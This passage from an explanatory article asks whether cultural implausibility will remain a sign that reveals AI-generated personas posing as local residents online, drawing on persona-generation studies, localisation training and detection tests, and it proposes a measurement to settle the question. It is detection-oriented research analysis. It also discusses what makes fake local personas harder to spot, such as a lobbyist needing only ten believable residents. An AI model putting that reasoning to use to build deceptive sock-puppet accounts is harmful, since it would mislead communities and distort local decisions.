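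Values surveys instead specify a person's beliefs and leave the model to invent the details of their life. For *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli chose ten variables from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in others. They had a small OpenAI model write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. Each persona then answered questions from the survey, and the researchers compared the answers with those of real people matched by continent, type of settlement and level of education.

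The average match was about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fewer than 60% of the questions matched closely. The comparison had no control group of personas without survey values, so it doesn't show whether adding those values improved the match. Greco and colleagues gave every combination equal weight, and they warn that some may be rare or implausible in real life. The model filled in the remaining details according to its own tendencies. One persona in five worked in education, most were in their thirties or forties, and North America and Europe dominated.

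### Further training on local data

Training changes the model's defaults, so nobody has to correct them in every prompt. It has made small models write in noticeably stronger dialect in Northern British and Indian English, but it hasn't reliably made social media replies harder for software to detect as AI-generated.

In an Italian test by Wang and colleagues, the annotator picked out the human news article 88% of the time when the alternative came from Anita, a version of Llama 3 8B with further training in Italian. The same annotator was right almost every time against GPT-4o and a version of Llama about fifty times larger. The small local model's text was therefore harder to recognise than that of two much stronger general models. But the stronger models' articles were recognisable mainly by their layout, so the Italian training may have changed the layout without adding much knowledge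 of Italy.

NVIDIA has combined skeletons with training by using its Japanese personas to generate conversations and then training a small model on them. According to NVIDIA, the model reached first place on Nejumi, a leaderboard for Japanese language models. The ranking doesn't show how much the personas contributed, since the model's other training also affects it. The method does suggest how localisation might spread, because anyone who uses such a model gets the benefit, even if they know nothing about Japanese census data.

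### The case that the cue will fade

The best argument that this sign will fade is that most cultural mistakes don't come from missing knowledge. The models that wrote the Indian stories could answer most questions about the details they got wrong, and newer models did better on the Polish culture test. Most of the localisation experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so the best current systems would probably leave fewer errors.

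Local data are growing for commercial reasons unrelated to fake accounts. NVIDIA expanded its persona data from one country to ten regions in 15 months, and it reuses the personas to train its own models. Companies that want customers in Brazil or Japan will keep paying for this work.

Cultural implausibility can also become a weaker sign even if models never reproduce a whole society. The errors that remain after better localisation show up mostly in large groups of personas, but a lobbyist may need only ten believable residents of Leeds. An account meant to influence one council vote doesn't have to last for years either.

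### The case that it will last

A place keeps changing after data about it are collected. The values survey behind the 93,312 personas ended in 2022, and a census is usually even older than that by the time the next one appears. Web search can find what newspapers have printed, but residents often know that a bus no longer stops outside the chemist's weeks before anyone writes it down, if anyone ever does, and even a better model can't find information that hasn't been recorded.

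Small communities produce less text, and the Bluesky results suggest that a model invents more when it has little to work from. Official statistics are also less detailed for smaller populations. Commercial demand for localisation is weakest in these places, so a company has much less reason to localise for one valley in Wales than for Brazil. Few readers could notice a mistake about such a valley, but they are the people a persona posing as a neighbour would have to convince.

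Time works against the persona as well. Suppose that each post has a 1% chance of containing something a local would find wrong, independently of the others. After 200 posts, the chance of at least one slip is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

To bring the chance of at least one error in 200 posts below half, the error rate per post would have to fall below about 0.35%. Each new claim also has to agree with all the earlier ones, and 200 claims make 19,900 pairs. A real woman can stay consistent by remembering her own life, but the model has to keep checking its claims against an invented one. Even within a single life story based on real posts, contradictions appeared in about one case in five.

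Developers may not try very hard to remove the remaining differences. The ten annotators in a study by Wang and colleagues preferred human writing only about half the time, and for emotional questions most preferred the model's reply. A company that trains its model to write what users like has little reason to make it as blunt, uneven or badly organised as a real pensioner.

The argument that this sign will fade depends on models applying what they know without being asked, which they often failed to do. The argument that personas will eventually slip depends on the error rate staying high enough to matter, and at 0.1% per post only 18% of personas would slip in 200 posts. It also doesn't account for real people's mistakes. If real residents wrote something odd in one post out of 200, 63% of them would have done so by their two-hundredth post, so a single slip would be very little evidence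 that a persona was AI-generated.

### A measurement that would decide between them

The two forecasts differ on what share of generated personas local readers will identify while wrongly accusing no more than 1% of real residents. Researchers would have to measure this share for short and long posting histories, in large cities and small communities. They would also have to repeat the test every year with the best available models and localisation, at a fixed cost per persona, because the argument about consistency is partly about expense.

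If cultural implausibility is fading as a cue, the share should fall towards 1% for all accounts, including those with hundreds of posts from small towns. If the cue lasts, the share may fall to that level for five posts from London but should stay well above it for 200 posts from a Welsh valley. A mixed result is quite possible, with the cue disappearing from short posting histories years before long ones.

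Existing studies contain parts of this test. The Indian study had local readers but no human writing for comparison, the Finnish one had real people but few questions, and Bae's audit had excellent official figures but no readers. Combining these parts would be expensive, mainly because the test needs many real residents. If readers accused none of 300 genuine people, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate of false accusations was below about 1%. With 60 people, the limit would be about 5%. The researchers would need 300 histories from each place they studied, and a small community may not have 300 people who post.
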